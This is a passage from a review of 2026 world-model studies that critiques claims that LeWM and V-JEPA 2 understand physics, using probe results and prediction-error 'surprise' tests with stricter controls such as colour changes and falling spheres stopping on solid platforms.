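*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tests LeWM's physical knowledge with both probes and measures of surprise. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, MLP probes read the positions of the cube and gripper with correlations of at least 0.998, but the correlation was only 0.39 for joint velocities and 0.16 for the cube's rotation about the vertical axis.

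DINO-WM reached 0.85 for joint velocities. Maes and colleagues attribute this to its pretrained encoder, but both models encode one frame at a time, and a single frame cannot show velocity. The result may instead come from a link between the arm's pose and its speed in the scripted recordings, or from leakage between neighbouring frames.

For the surprise test, the team either moved objects abruptly to random places or changed an object's colour. LeWM's prediction error rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments, but not after the colour changes. The team concludes that the model reliably detects physically implausible events. Jumps are an easy test, though, because a model that always predicted no change would also have a large error after a jump.

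Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used more demanding controls. LeWM's prediction error rose when they gave it the wrong action for an observed outcome, so the model uses actions. But the error also rose when they changed only colours, and larger colour changes raised it more than the wrong action did.

Hristov and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2 on scenes in which a falling sphere either stopped at the height of a platform or kept falling. In half the scenes the platform was solid, so the sphere could not fall through it, and in the other half it had an opening, so the sphere could not stop in mid-air. The model's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both cases, even though stopping was the only possible outcome when the platform was solid. A single error threshold, set on separate scenes, wrongly classified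 about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every sphere that came to rest on a solid platform.
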